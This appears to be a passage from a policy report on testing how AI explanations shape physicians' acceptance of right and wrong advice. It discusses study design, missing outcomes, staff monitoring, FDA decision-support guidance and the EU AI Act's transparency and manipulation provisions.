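A dashboard that tracked only overall acceptance would show 80% before and after, even though the physicians' accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, assuming each case has two possible answers. Detecting the drop requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

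Such a change takes longer to detect when the tool is rarely wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, a hospital needs about 97 cases of wrong advice with each version of the explanation, even if every decision is independent. That requires about 485 total cases per version if the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and about 1,940 if it is wrong 5% of the time, so smaller hospitals would have to pool their data.

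### Comparing versions fairly

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too, such as new residents arriving or a flu season bringing in easier cases. Hospitals could avoid this by having the software choose at random which explanation to show, either for each case or for each physician. Randomizing by case requires fewer physicians, but habits they form with one version may carry over to the other. A staggered rollout is easier to manage. Departments switch on different dates in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

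The hospital should retest whenever the explanation changes, even if the underlying model and its advice stay the same. It can't rely on staff to report problems with the new explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, and showed them correct predictions with reasons from two different explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that had triggered the alert, while the second method didn't list that sign at all. The clinicians were not greatly concerned about such discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate, but on a real ward they would not yet know whether it was.

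The clinicians also thought that explanations mattered less once users were familiar with a tool. If so, an effect that a hospital measures at launch may fade, and the hospital would need to repeat the comparison later.

Hospitals can do some of the retesting before any patient is involved. Gaube and colleagues suggested using a library of curated cases to show new users a tool's strengths and weaknesses. A hospital could use a similar library to compare an old and a new explanation, because it would already know the correct diagnoses and could include as much wrong advice as the test needed.

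### Missing outcomes

Hospitals never learn the correct diagnosis in many cases. Whether they learn it depends partly on whether the physician accepted the tool's advice, because a disagreement may lead to another scan, but often nobody reviews the case after she agrees.

In the example above, suppose the hospital eventually discovers all the wrong advice that physicians rejected but only half of what they accepted. With the old explanation, it would find 40 acceptances and 120 rejections, and calculate that physicians accepted 25% of wrong advice. With the new one, it would calculate 43%. Both figures are too low, but the increase is still visible. Now suppose the new explanation is so reassuring that physicians also order fewer follow-up tests, and the hospital discovers only a quarter of the wrong advice they accepted. It would then calculate 27%, only slightly above the 25% for the old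 explanation, and could miss the harm.

To avoid this, experts who haven't seen the tool's advice or explanation could review a random sample of all cases, including those where the physician and the tool agreed. When outcomes such as recovery depend on treatment, they are a poor substitute for a confirmed diagnosis, because following bad advice can produce results that seem to confirm it, as the first drug experiment showed.

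### Consent and surveillance of staff

Randomising explanations means experimenting on care, even if only slightly. This is easiest to defend when the hospital would willingly use either version for everyone and has no good evidence that one is worse. An ethics committee should decide whether patients need to give specific consent, and the hospital should agree in advance on a result that would stop the trial. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that physicians who use AI must still meet the requirements of informed consent, which include telling patients the reasons for a recommended therapy. A physician cannot fully explain those reasons if the AI guides her decisions "more than [she is] aware of", a phrase the paper quotes.

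The same logs show how fast each physician works and how often she accepts wrong advice. If managers use the logs to rank staff, physicians have an incentive to manipulate the figures, for example by waiting a few seconds before clicking "accept". The rankings would also be unreliable, because a physician who accepts half of all wrong advice in the long run could easily accept anywhere from two to eight of the next ten wrong recommendations.

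A hospital could reduce both problems by reporting results for each version of the explanation and showing each physician's individual results only to that physician. It should tell staff what the software records before recording begins, though staff who know they are being monitored may be more careful than usual.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. The software must:

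1. not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns such as heart traces
2. display, analyse or print medical information
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional
4. enable the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that analyses radiographs or photographs of moles fails the first condition and remains a device, however well it explains its output. Urgency can also rule out an exemption, because the FDA thinks professionals in a hurry are unlikely to have time for an independent review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation by Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives the example of software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis. By the same logic, the model that Brown and colleagues used to predict deterioration within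 24 hours would probably count as a device. So the independent-review test leaves out many of the tools on which researchers have tested explanations.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that they give information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected values, and says it is helpful for professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient. The agency therefore favours a mixture of global and local explanations.

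The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. It warns that this bias can lead them to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared. It also says that urgency makes the bias worse, citing a single conference paper from 2004.

But the fourth condition concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. A physician may have everything she needs to review the advice independently and still not do so, or the explanation may persuade her to accept a wrong answer. The agency says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether they meet the condition. That testing could include giving physicians wrong advice, but the agency doesn't ask for this. If a developer tested only whether physicians could understand the explanation, a fluent but misleading one might pass.

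### The EU's rules on transparency and oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers, among other things, to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard its output.

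A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias by putting a warning in the manual, but the experiments on warnings give little reason to expect that to help much.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment moved the date for AI in such products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, is 2 December 2027, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also reports. The duties on medical devices could also become narrower, because the provisional deal of May 2026 included a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where medical-device law already has similar requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026).

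Tools that hospitals already use may escape the EU AI Act's requirements for longer. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that systems on the market before the deadlines need to comply only if they are significantly modified, with a later deadline for systems intended for public authorities. She wrote before the text was final, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the amended Act still has a grace period. Replacing a heat map with a written explanation could change physicians' decisions, yet it may not count as a significant modification.

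### Could an explanation be illegal manipulation?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the use of subliminal techniques that operate beyond a person's consciousness, and of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

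An ordinary explanation could meet part of this test. A box might lead a physician to a diagnosis she would not otherwise have made, and a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm. But she can see the box, so it isn't subliminal, even if she doesn't realise how much it affects her. Its designers also usually mean to inform her. A vendor would come closer to breaking the law if it found that a certain wording made physicians accept more wrong advice and kept it because high acceptance rates help sell the tool.

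The 2026 amendment also adds bans to Article 5, but they concern sexual imagery, not persuasion, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### What reporting guidelines ask

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, sets out what researchers should include when they publish early clinical evaluations of AI decision support. It asks them to describe how they studied human factors (how people interact with the system) and to report the system's usability, how far users agreed with it, and whether its recommendations changed their minds. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for randomised trials, asks researchers to state which version of the algorithm they tested. The version may not identify the explanation, which can change while the algorithm stays the same.

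Researchers could follow either guideline without comparing decisions made with and without an explanation. The FDA's fourth condition and the AI Act's Articles 13 and 14 don't explicitly require that comparison either. When a hospital buys a tool, the contract could require the vendor to report how often physicians accept right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation, and to give notice before changing what physicians see.
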